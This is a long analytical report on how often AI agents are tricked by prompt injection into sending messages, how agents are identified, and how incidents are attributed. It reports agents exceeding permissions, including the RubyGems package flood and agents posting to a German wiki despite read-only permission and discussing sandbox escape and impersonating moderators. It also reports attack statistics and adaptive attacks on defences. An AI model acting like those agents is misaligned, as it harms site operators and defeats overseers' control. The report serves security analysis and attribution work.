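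In a separate test, OpenAI measured how often agents sent unauthorised messages when no attacker had planted instructions. It gave agents office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. The rate of unauthorised external communication was 12.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for Astra. Adding a written policy on when to ask the user first reduced these rates to 8.4% and 1.4%. Some unwanted messages will therefore not be the result of an attack.

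Another OpenAI test did include planted instructions. Agents doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board that encouraged them to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so 52% isn't the rate to expect in everyday use.

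### How much depends on safeguards and setting

Safeguards around a model, such as a filter that scans what it reads, can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent with Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Those rates are with the model's extended reasoning on. With reasoning off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

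Safeguards don't always help this much. Anthropic earlier tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones.

The rate also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat describes February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in which an attack on a restricted coding agent failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Coding results are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks succeed against an agent that reads mail in a browser.

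Attacks succeed less often against newer models than these figures suggest. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, and that the Gray Swan rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In early 2025, Li and colleagues got Anthropic's agent to send a fraudulent email in all ten trials.

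Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. But the testers chose the scenarios, and an attacker will look for situations they left out.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out an exception. The model became less resistant to instructions in text that users paste in, although it became more resistant to instructions in web pages and tools. If an employee of the furniture shop pasted a customer's email into a chat and asked for a reply, the customer's words would reach the model as part of the user's own message, where it has the most reason to follow them.

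### What repeated attempts do

An attacker can usually try more than once, and writing to a shop's support address costs almost nothing. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

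If *p* is 1% and the attacker sends 100 emails, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th email.

Real attempts aren't independent, so published success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, while the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer, the formula predicts almost certain success within 200 attempts, but the measured rates were 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

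The main reason is probably that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all agents fall for an attack 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each agent, the attacker has fooled only about 43% of them, and more attempts could never raise this above 50%. Opus 4.5's results fit this pattern. Of the cases that survived ten attempts, about 44% failed by the hundredth. If each attempt had a constant 4.7% chance of success, nearly all of these cases would have failed.

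Uneven difficulty makes the formula overestimate the attacker's chance of success, but an attacker who learns can make it underestimate that chance. The attacking model behind the resignation letter read a trace of each failure before it tried again, so its later attempts had a better chance than its first. The shop can also adapt, for example by blocking a sender after the first suspicious email.

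By the same formula, at least one of fifteen independent attempts on Astra would succeed about 3.1% of the time if each had a 0.21% chance. Uneven difficulty could only lower that figure. Gray Swan estimated 8.5%, so the number of attempts can't explain the whole difference between Astra's two rates, and Gray Swan's individual attacks must have succeeded at least 0.6% of the time. One likely reason for this higher rate is that OpenAI uses the GPT-Red approach in training as well as in testing, so Astra had been trained against attacks like those in OpenAI's own test.

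If an attacker emails 10,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of being fooled, the expected number of successes is 100, whether or not the attempts are independent. The actual number can vary much more if all the agents use the same model with similar instructions, because one email may then fool thousands of them or none.

### Attackers who adapt

In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge, which began in December 2024, participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant's inbox to try to make the assistant send messages. To win, an email had to be among those the assistant retrieved, escape detection, and make it send another email with specified contents to a specified address. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) report 208,095 unique submissions from 839 participants, who could revise their emails after each failure.

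The organisers tried several defences, separately and together. One marked outside text to help the model distinguish it from instructions. Others used a trained filter, a second model as a judge, or a detector that checked the main model's internal activity for signs that its task had changed. Some participants still got defended assistants to send the email. The assistants used Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, which were small models even then, so the attacks' success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The email went to an address that stood in for the attacker's own, which makes the task closer to theft than to deceiving a customer.

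A contest with more attempts tested more capable agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (roughly 3%) succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from its user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models have since been replaced, but participants found some attacks that worked across many scenarios and on several companies' models.

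Opus 4.5's rate in that contest was about a ninth of the 4.7% in The Decoder's report. The contest counted every attempt, including clumsy ones, while the 4.7% is for an attack that was already strong. A low average across all attempts therefore doesn't mean an operator is safe from someone who reuses the best ones.

Defences that looked strong when published also do worse against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's restrictions). They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. The earlier evaluations had largely used fixed collections of known attacks, which a defence can be trained to recognise.

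Some system cards had the same weakness. VentureBeat reports that for the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, OpenAI tested prompt injection only through connected apps and only with attacks it already knew. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models score too well for it to distinguish them. Anthropic has used adaptive attackers in several tests. In one test of coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 (Digital Applied, 2026).

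A model that resists known kinds of attack can be vulnerable to an unfamiliar one. GPT-5.2 resisted almost all planted instructions but fell for about half of the attacks that forged facts such as an email's sender. A false payment notice could rely on either method, so a low success rate for planted instructions reflects only part of the risk.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a real breach. Calculating a real rate would require counting all the malicious messages that agents read, including those they ignored. It would also require knowing which agents could send messages, since a hijacked assistant that can only summarise mail can't relay anything.

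Criminals are evidently attempting these attacks. In October 2026, the email security company Barracuda reported phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants, and Sublime Security, also an email security company, reported an invoice-fraud campaign on 22 October. A malicious email in an inbox is evidence of an attempt, but not that an assistant obeyed it. Establishing that would take a record of what the assistant did next or a message that reached somebody else.

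The Grok cases show that these attacks can succeed outside tests, because Grok sent strangers' content under its own name. But nobody has published how many similar requests Grok received and didn't fulfil, so these cases don't give a success rate.

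## Can a recipient tell that an agent sent a message, and for whom?

A recipient can sometimes verify which company's software sent a message, and some systems also name the user the software was acting for. None of the usual methods shows who wrote the message.

Suppose the furniture shop also sells through an online marketplace, and its agent answers buyers through the marketplace's website. A stranger's email tricks the agent into posting a message that gives a buyer false bank details. Attribution, which means establishing who stands behind an agent's action, then involves five questions:

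1. Which software acted? It was the shop's support agent, and not an employee using a browser.
2. Who operates it? The shop does.
3. Which user did it act for? It acted for the owner, who told it that morning to deal with the inbox.
4. Did that user authorise this act? She authorised it to answer buyers, but not to give them a stranger's bank details.
5. Who wrote the content? The stranger did.

The marketplace can learn these answers only from the request itself, and knowing one doesn't tell it the next. Surapani and colleagues point out, for example, that knowing which agent sent a request doesn't establish that the agent may take the requested action on somebody's behalf.

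### Names and network addresses

When a program requests a web page, it normally includes a line of text called the User-Agent, which names the program. Many companies give their agents a distinctive name there so that websites can recognise them. But *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that anyone can pose as a particular agent, because the program chooses this text and the website can't check it. An honest agent that runs on Chromium, the software underlying the Chrome browser, may also give Chromium's name instead of its own so that pages display properly.

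Companies also publish the ranges of IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) from which their agents connect. An address is harder to fake than a name, because the website sends its reply there. However, many agents run on machines rented from a cloud platform. The platform lists the addresses as its own and the agent's company lists them again, but little connects the company's list to whoever is renting the machines. A company can buy addresses for its agents alone, but they are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. Published ranges also help little with an agent built into a browser on the user's own computer, because it normally connects from the user's home or office.

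### How an agent signs a web request

HTTP Message Signatures, a standard also known as RFC 9421, lets a program sign chosen parts of a web request, much as DKIM lets a mail service sign an email. A working group called Web Bot Auth is adapting it for agents and other automated traffic. The group belongs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. In Meunier and Major's draft, the process works as follows:

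1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key at a web address, usually a fixed location on its own domain.
2. For each request, the agent's software chooses which parts to sign. These must include the website's name or the full address of the page, along with the address where the public key can be found. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
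3. The software writes these items out in a fixed format, signs the result with the private key and attaches the signature to the request.
4. The website fetches the public key from the stated address, unless it already has a copy.
5. The website writes out the same items from the request it received and checks them against the signature.

Until the website completes the check, the stated address is unverified, and the draft forbids websites from basing any policy on it. If the check succeeds, the website knows that someone holding a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. It can then limit, allow or block that address as it would an IP address. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

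If the key is at the fixed location on a domain, the website can also identify the domain that the key belongs to. But that domain may be the provider's, because the draft proposes that providers own the signing keys. If the furniture shop rents its agent from an AI company, the marketplace may learn the AI company's name but not the shop's.

By default, the signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the text of a posted message. If the software signs only the website's name and the key's address, the signature is valid for any page on that website and any text until it expires, and the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Anyone who sees the request could attach the same signature to a different message. The agent can prevent this by also signing a digest, a short fingerprint of the body. Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated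 requests only fetch pages, and a compulsory digest would force agents to hold back data they could otherwise stream. A marketplace that accepts messages from agents still has good reason to ask for one.

Even some people at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, doubted that these signatures were secure enough. On an IETF mailing list in October 2025, Patton (2025), an engineer there, and Jonathan Hoyland proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries the request, so that a copied signature would be useless on another connection. The current draft instead works only at the level of the web request and relies on expiry times and on agents signing more parts of it. The draft also has no way to revoke a stolen key. The provider can remove the key from its published list, but a website with a stored copy may keep accepting it until the copy expires.

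The protocol is not yet a standard. The working group approved Meunier and Major's document as its own draft on 1 September 2026, aiming to make it a standard, and this version expires on 5 March 2027. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which runs a public demonstration server, and Major works at Google. A website can check signatures itself or leave this to a company whose servers receive its traffic first. Signing and checking are both optional, so the method identifies only agents whose providers want websites to recognise them.

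### Tokens that name the user and the agent

Signed requests don't identify users, and Meunier and Major deliberately leave delegation for separate work. Token Exchange (RFC 8693), an extension of the delegation standard OAuth, can fill part of this gap. The agent sends an authorisation server a token that represents the user, and can add one that represents itself. The server returns a new token for the service the agent wants to use. Its "sub" (subject) field names the user, and its "act" (actor) field names the agent. If the agent hands the work to a second agent, the next token can name the second agent as the current actor and nest the first inside that entry as an earlier actor.

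With such a token, the marketplace could see that the shop's owner is acting through her support agent. The standard also allows a token that names only the user, in which case the marketplace couldn't tell from the token that an agent was involved.

Like other OAuth permissions, the token can show that the owner authorised messages to buyers in general, but not that she wanted this one sent.

*Delegation Without Trust*, from 31 August 2026, compares nine standards and related technologies with eight requirements for agents that pass authority to one another:

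- Every agent's authority can be traced to a human's grant.
- Each handoff can only narrow that authority.
- A token works only for the program that received it.
- Tokens expire quickly.
- Keys change automatically.
- Revoking a permission takes effect promptly everywhere.
- A tamper-evident log connects each privileged action to a chain of authority.
- Software outside the model decides what the agent may do.

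According to the paper, Token Exchange fully meets the requirements for traceable authority and short-lived tokens, and partly meets those for narrowing and logging. It doesn't meet the other four, and no standard in the comparison meets all eight. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose, and they invite others to check their judgements.

They also examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which are common software for building agents. By default, none of the three meets any of the eight requirements, although developers can add the missing parts. The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. They say the first agent is commonly given one broad credential, which it passes unchanged to other agents and tools. A service that receives this credential can't tell which agent is using it, so even the first attribution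 question has no answer.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has better rules for authorisation, including short-lived tokens that work only with a particular server. But the rules provide no record of how authority passed from one agent to another, and many services don't apply them. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth servers the team tested had at least one authentication flaw. These figures cover services, not agents, but an agent has little reason to identify itself to a service that doesn't require it.

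VotalAI's researchers built a prototype to supply what the standards lack. At each handoff, it issues a narrower token tied to the program that receives it and logs the whole chain. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked agent could take an average of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. The researchers haven't yet tested the prototype with a language model. As with capabilities, a hijacked support agent could still send a buyer a false message, because messaging buyers is its task.

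### Identifiers that describe the agent

A signature gives a website an address but little idea of what to expect from the agent. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a separate draft, proposes a file in which an agent's provider publishes its identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. A website could compare the stated rate with the agent's actual rate and investigate if they differ widely.

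The provider writes this description itself, so the stated purpose is only as reliable as the provider. Even an honest description wouldn't reveal that an agent was relaying an attacker's message. If the shop's agent had a card giving its purpose as customer support, it would still appear to the marketplace to be doing customer support when it posted the false bank details.

Companies also need identifiers for agents on their own systems. The VotalAI prototype uses identities modelled on SPIFFE, a standard that gives each running program a cryptographic identity and changes its keys automatically. The prototype ties every token to such an identity, so a thief can't use a stolen token from another program without also presenting the victim program's identity. In one test, an attacker who could present that identity did use a stolen token. The researchers had expected this, because the method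 depends on the system identifying programs correctly.

### A valid signature on the attacker's words

Suppose the shop adopts all of these methods, so its agent signs every request along with a digest of the body and presents a token that names the owner and the agent. The stranger then uses an email to trick the agent into writing to the buyer, and the software signs this request like any other. The marketplace finds that the signature is valid, the token is genuine and the owner has permission to message buyers.

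The digest also shows that nobody changed the message after the agent's software signed it. But the stranger influenced the agent earlier, when it read the email. The marketplace now has stronger evidence that the shop's agent sent the false bank details, but still none that a stranger supplied them.

| Method | Which software acted? | Who operates it? | Which user? | Did the user authorise this act? | Who wrote the content? |
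|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMARC pass on an email | No answer | The sender's domain | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| User-Agent name | An unverified claim | At most an unverified claim | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Published IP range | A program on a listed machine | Perhaps only the provider or cloud platform | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Signed web request | A program using a key from a known address | At most a domain, perhaps the provider's | No answer | No answer | No answer |
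| Token with an actor claim | The named agent | Only if the token includes it | The named user | Only the kind of act | No answer |
| Agent card | The provider's own description | The provider's own description | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The last column is empty because every method describes the sender, and the sender here is genuine. Meunier and Major's method lets an agent add a signed statement of its intent to a request, but a tricked agent would presumably sign a statement that it was informing a buyer about a payment, because that is what it thought it was doing. Identifying the stranger would require provenance tracking inside the shop's system.

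The buyer may learn even less than the marketplace. The signature and token go to the marketplace's server, and she sees only a message from the shop unless the marketplace shows her more. If the marketplace labeled messages from agents, she would know that software had written to her, but the same label would appear on every honest answer from the shop.

### What identification costs

Identifying an agent can also expose the person using it. Meunier and Major acknowledge that signing reduces anonymity. They advise providers to use keys that represent a company, a role or a service, because a key tied to one person would let websites track that person. This works well for a large service whose thousands of users share a key, but it is harder for someone who runs an agent alone. In one of the draft's examples, an agent publishes its key at an address containing the name of its user, Alice.

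The privacy advice therefore conflicts with full attribution. A key shared by thousands of users protects each user's privacy because it doesn't show which of them sent a request. For a website to identify the user, someone has to give it a token that names her or keep a record that links the request to her.

An agent that wants to stay anonymous can leave its requests unsigned. Meunier and Major say that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, and that their protocol gives websites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. But the protocol lets a website refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. If most well-known agents signed their requests, websites could start refusing unsigned ones, including those from people whose ordinary browsers were mistaken for bots.

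Another objection is that companies such as Cloudflare and Google could end up deciding which agents may use the web. A company that checks signatures for thousands of websites can also offer them a list of agents to admit, and many small websites would probably accept its default. An agent missing from that list could lose access to all of those websites, even if its signature is valid.

The design partly answers this objection. Anyone with a domain can publish a key without asking a central authority or making arrangements with each website, and this costs much less than buying a block of IP addresses. The draft also has no mechanism for websites to share opinions about an agent. But a network company could still build one, because the draft leaves all decisions about whom to trust to the websites and whoever works for them.

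### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

A large website can also exclude agents on its own. Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, can log in to a user's Amazon account, view products and start purchases. In a complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it told Perplexity that agents must act transparently in its store and that Comet wasn't allowed there. Amazon set up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025. According to the complaint, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it.

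Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user, and Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising. Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold about a week later, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

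The dispute depended on who accesses a website when an agent visits it for someone, a question close to attribution. Perplexity argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit agreed on 4 August 2026 and lifted the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the ruling as saying that when a user gives the agent a task there, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law.

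Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' rogue actions and should be able to set the terms on which agents enter, according to MLex (2026). On 10 September, the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

The case went back to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling was about who accesses a computer under laws against hacking. It didn't decide whether a website's terms of use can require agents to identify themselves. Amazon may have a better chance with the contract argument because its customers agree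 to its terms.

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before filing the complaint. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's terms. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords, which go into secure storage. Amazon evidently recognised Muse without its cooperation, so a website with enough resources can sometimes tell for itself that it is dealing with an agent.

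Amazon's spokesperson said that such services should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. These demands work against each other because an agent that signs its requests is easier to block, so a company that expects Amazon to refuse its agent has a reason not to sign. A law or contract could require identification, but as long as signing is voluntary, the agents that websites most want to exclude are the least likely to sign.

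The August ruling is also hard to apply to a tricked agent. The court treated access as the user's because the user had given the agent a task. If a stranger's text on a product page led a shopping agent to post a review or message a seller from the user's account, the user would have started the visit but never asked for the message. Amazon would see a logged-in customer whether or not the user had asked for it.

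## How is an agent's message traced to a responsible party afterwards?

Investigators usually start with what an agent has left in public, then look for a company whose agents behave the same way. Two incidents from 2026 show how well this works, one in which agents flooded a public code library with packages and another in which agents used an old German wiki as a message board. Nobody has reported an outside attacker steering either group, so the incidents are evidence about attribution but not about how strangers get agents to relay messages.

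### The flood at RubyGems

RubyGems distributes packages of reusable code for the programming language Ruby. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) say the first package they attribute to an OpenAI agent dates from 5 May 2026. They count more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems suspended new sign-ups on 12 May, removed more than 500 malicious packages and reopened sign-ups on 16 May. The agents uploaded five more packages later that month and 83 on 18 June.

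Early accounts of the RubyGems attack did not mention agents. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reported that it targeted the service's engineers and staff. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) called the technique deliberate and sophisticated, and said the attribution was unconfirmed. The security company Socket found more than 150 packages that collected data from UK local government websites, which was puzzling because the data was already public.

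Kitts and colleagues published the link to OpenAI on 11 September, four months after the flood. They based it on these clues, some of which come from The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), which quotes their report:

| Clue | Where it appeared | Who else could have left it |
|---|---|---|
| "oai" in the package name | Hundreds of packages | Anyone who uploads a package |
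| "oai" as the author | 15 packages | Anyone who uploads a package |
| A Gmail address beginning with "openai" | One package | Anyone who opens such an account |
| Contents that a detector judged to be entirely AI-generated | The packages they tested | Anyone who uses a language model |
| Mentions of r.jina.ai, a web-reading service that the wiki agents used heavily | 1,397 packages | Anyone who uses the same service |
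| 49 of the same files that the wiki agents accessed | The June activity | Someone with the same tasks, or a reader of the wiki |

Kitts and colleagues treat the packages' AI-generated contents as evidence of a swarm of agents, but not of OpenAI's involvement. Even the inference that there was a swarm is weak, because a human attacker could have asked a language model to write the packages.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a blog post that shares the report's title, finds the retrieval habits most convincing. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, so resemblance to them is better evidence than a name. The most specific resemblance is the 49 shared files, but these connect the wiki to the June activity, not to the May flood. The May agents used similar methods to seek other files, mostly UK local government data.

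An impostor could hardly have copied those methods from DseWiki, because the agents first managed to post there on 24 May, after the flood. But the methods might come from a particular model, in which case another company's agents running on that model could use them too. OpenAI is therefore the most likely source, but the clues don't rule out one of its customers.

The report's title states OpenAI's responsibility as a fact, but its text says "we believe". Kitts and colleagues worked only from public packages and conversations with the affected services. They had no access to the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI keeps internally, so they could not say why the agents acted as they did. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, reported on 15 September that OpenAI was investigating the claim, which is less than the confirmation it gave for the wiki.

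According to Kitts and colleagues, the agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys through a flaw that nobody had yet reported. In July, a technical lead at Ruby Central, the organisation that runs RubyGems, disclosed a caching fault that could give one account's key to somebody else for up to an hour. RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) says that a review of the access logs found no sign of anyone using a key maliciously. But those logs covered only a recent part of the years in which the fault had existed, so Ruby Central couldn't rule out theft.

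Other records helped preserve evidence after RubyGems removed the packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), an entry in a public database of software security problems, lists one of the "oai" packages by name and its three versions. Investigators can use such an entry to confirm that a package existed, but the name in it is no more reliable than it was on RubyGems.

### The message board on DseWiki

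*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by agents on DseWiki and related sites. DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers, which people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed research tasks with permission to read the web but not to write to it. They used the wiki to share answers and coordinate.

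Published totals of suspected agent edits differ partly because they cover different sites. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives roughly 17,000 for DseWiki alone, while Reuters reported more than 15,000.

The agents signed their posts with names they had made up. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports more than 3,700 such names, including "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses on Microsoft Azure. OpenAI uses Azure, but anyone can rent a machine there, so the addresses narrowed the search but did not identify a company.

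The best public evidence came from the addresses that visited the wiki. Those that Von Arx and colleagues connect to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June and returned only on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited the wiki.

Visits alone would show only that people at OpenAI knew about the page. The sudden stop suggests that someone who had seen it could also switch the agents off. Von Arx and colleagues consider this the likely explanation, though a test could also have ended on schedule that day. They could compare the visits with the stop because this wiki publicly logs its visitors' addresses. Most websites keep such records private, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has looked at its own agents' posts.

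OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. The day after the report came out, it acknowledged that they had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE. It promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records that OpenAI disputed the word "hacking" and said it had not seen the report before publication.

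Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before. According to the report, colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

The affected sites didn't necessarily learn what OpenAI knew. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. Kitts and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems of any involvement. As Willison points out, OpenAI had either failed to find the RubyGems activity in its logs or found it and said nothing.

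Volunteers have since searched for other traces of agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group that connected likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Most finds consist of a few posts, and for most of the agents, the volunteers couldn't tell which company had run them.

A large site may be able to do more. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published its own investigation and a list of edits it attributed to OpenAI's agents. Even though it was investigating its own services, it was less certain about some other agents, which had taken notes on a public notepad. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, quotes it as saying that these were "likely operated by OpenAI".

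### What could a stranger conclude from the names?

If a volunteer at RubyGems had noticed the package names on 12 May, before anyone knew about the wiki, they could reasonably have concluded that one person or program had produced most of the packages. Many of the names followed the same pattern, with "oai", a few more letters and a string of digits. The names were much weaker evidence of who had produced them.

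The letters "oai" could refer to OpenAI or to the Open Archives Initiative, which publishes a protocol for sharing library records. RubyGems has long offered a legitimate package called "oai" for that protocol. If the letters did mean OpenAI, a customer's agent running on an OpenAI model might have used them just as readily as one of the company's own agents. A person who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could also easily have typed them into every field.

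The value of a clue depends on how much more often it would appear if the suspicion were true. In terms of odds,

odds after the clue = odds before × P(clue if OpenAI) ÷ P(clue if someone else)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the volunteer starts with odds of 1 to 9 that OpenAI ran the agents, and thinks OpenAI's agents are five times as likely as anyone else's to use such names. The names raise the odds to 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. If the volunteer suspects a deliberate impostor, the factor of five shrinks towards one, because an impostor would make sure to use the name. Access to 49 of the same obscure files would justify a much larger factor, since an impostor would first have to know which files to seek.

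The wiki gives another reason to distrust the names agents give themselves. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents discussed ways to impersonate the site's moderators. An agent willing to do that could also send messages under a company's name.

Still, the names on the wiki did point to the right company, so ignoring them would also have been a mistake. They gave the volunteer enough reason to send OpenAI a list of packages and upload times and ask it to check its records, but not enough to accuse it in public. A provider can compare such a list with its records of what its agents did. Anthropic checked its own logs in this way before disclosing in October 2026 that its agents had taken unintended actions on real websites. Investigators without those records rely on the provider to answer. Fortune (2026) reports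 that Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, said OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked about incidents similar to its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### From a sender to somebody who must pay

Leitner told Reuters that it was important not to blame the AI, which was only doing what its makers had created it to do. The law also generally treats software as something a person uses, not as a party that can be sued. But the rules discussed below concern contracts, email and statements to customers, so they would offer little help to the operator of DseWiki, who had no contract with OpenAI and spent hours cleaning up posts.

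Suppose the furniture shop's customer believed the false notice and paid into the stranger's account. Finding the operator is easy because the notice came from the shop's address. Finding the stranger depends on whether the shop kept the original email and can connect it to the notice, and on what the bank knows about the account. If the stranger has disappeared with the money, the customer and the shop have to settle which of them bears the loss.

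#### The UN model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The law has force only in countries that enact it. It covers the use of automated systems, including AI systems, to form or perform contracts.

Its attribution rule first applies any procedure the parties have agreed on. If there is none, the rule attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. That points to the shop rather than the model provider, because the shop uses the agent to write to customers about their orders.

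The shop could reply that it never used the agent for the purpose of announcing a stranger's bank account. That reply has some merit if "purpose" means the particular message, but then almost no mistake by an agent could be attributed to anyone. It seems more natural to read "purpose" as the general job of writing to customers, which would make the notice attributable to the shop.

Under a separate provision, which countries may leave out, the other party can't rely on a system's action if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the operator didn't expect it. The shop might meet the first condition, although prompt injection is now a well-known risk. The second would be harder to meet, because the notice came from the right address and included the customer's correct order number. The shop would have to argue that a sudden change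 of bank details should have made her suspicious.

#### Electronic agents in American contract law

Every US state except New York has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in some form. The act applies when both parties have agreed to do business electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct. It defines an electronic agent as an automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to records "without review or action by an individual". The shop's support agent fits this definition whenever it sends an email that no employee has checked.

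Under the Act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. According to the official comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, which is considered their tool. One example is a company's computer programmed to order goods when stock reaches certain levels. The order binds the company even though no employee saw it.

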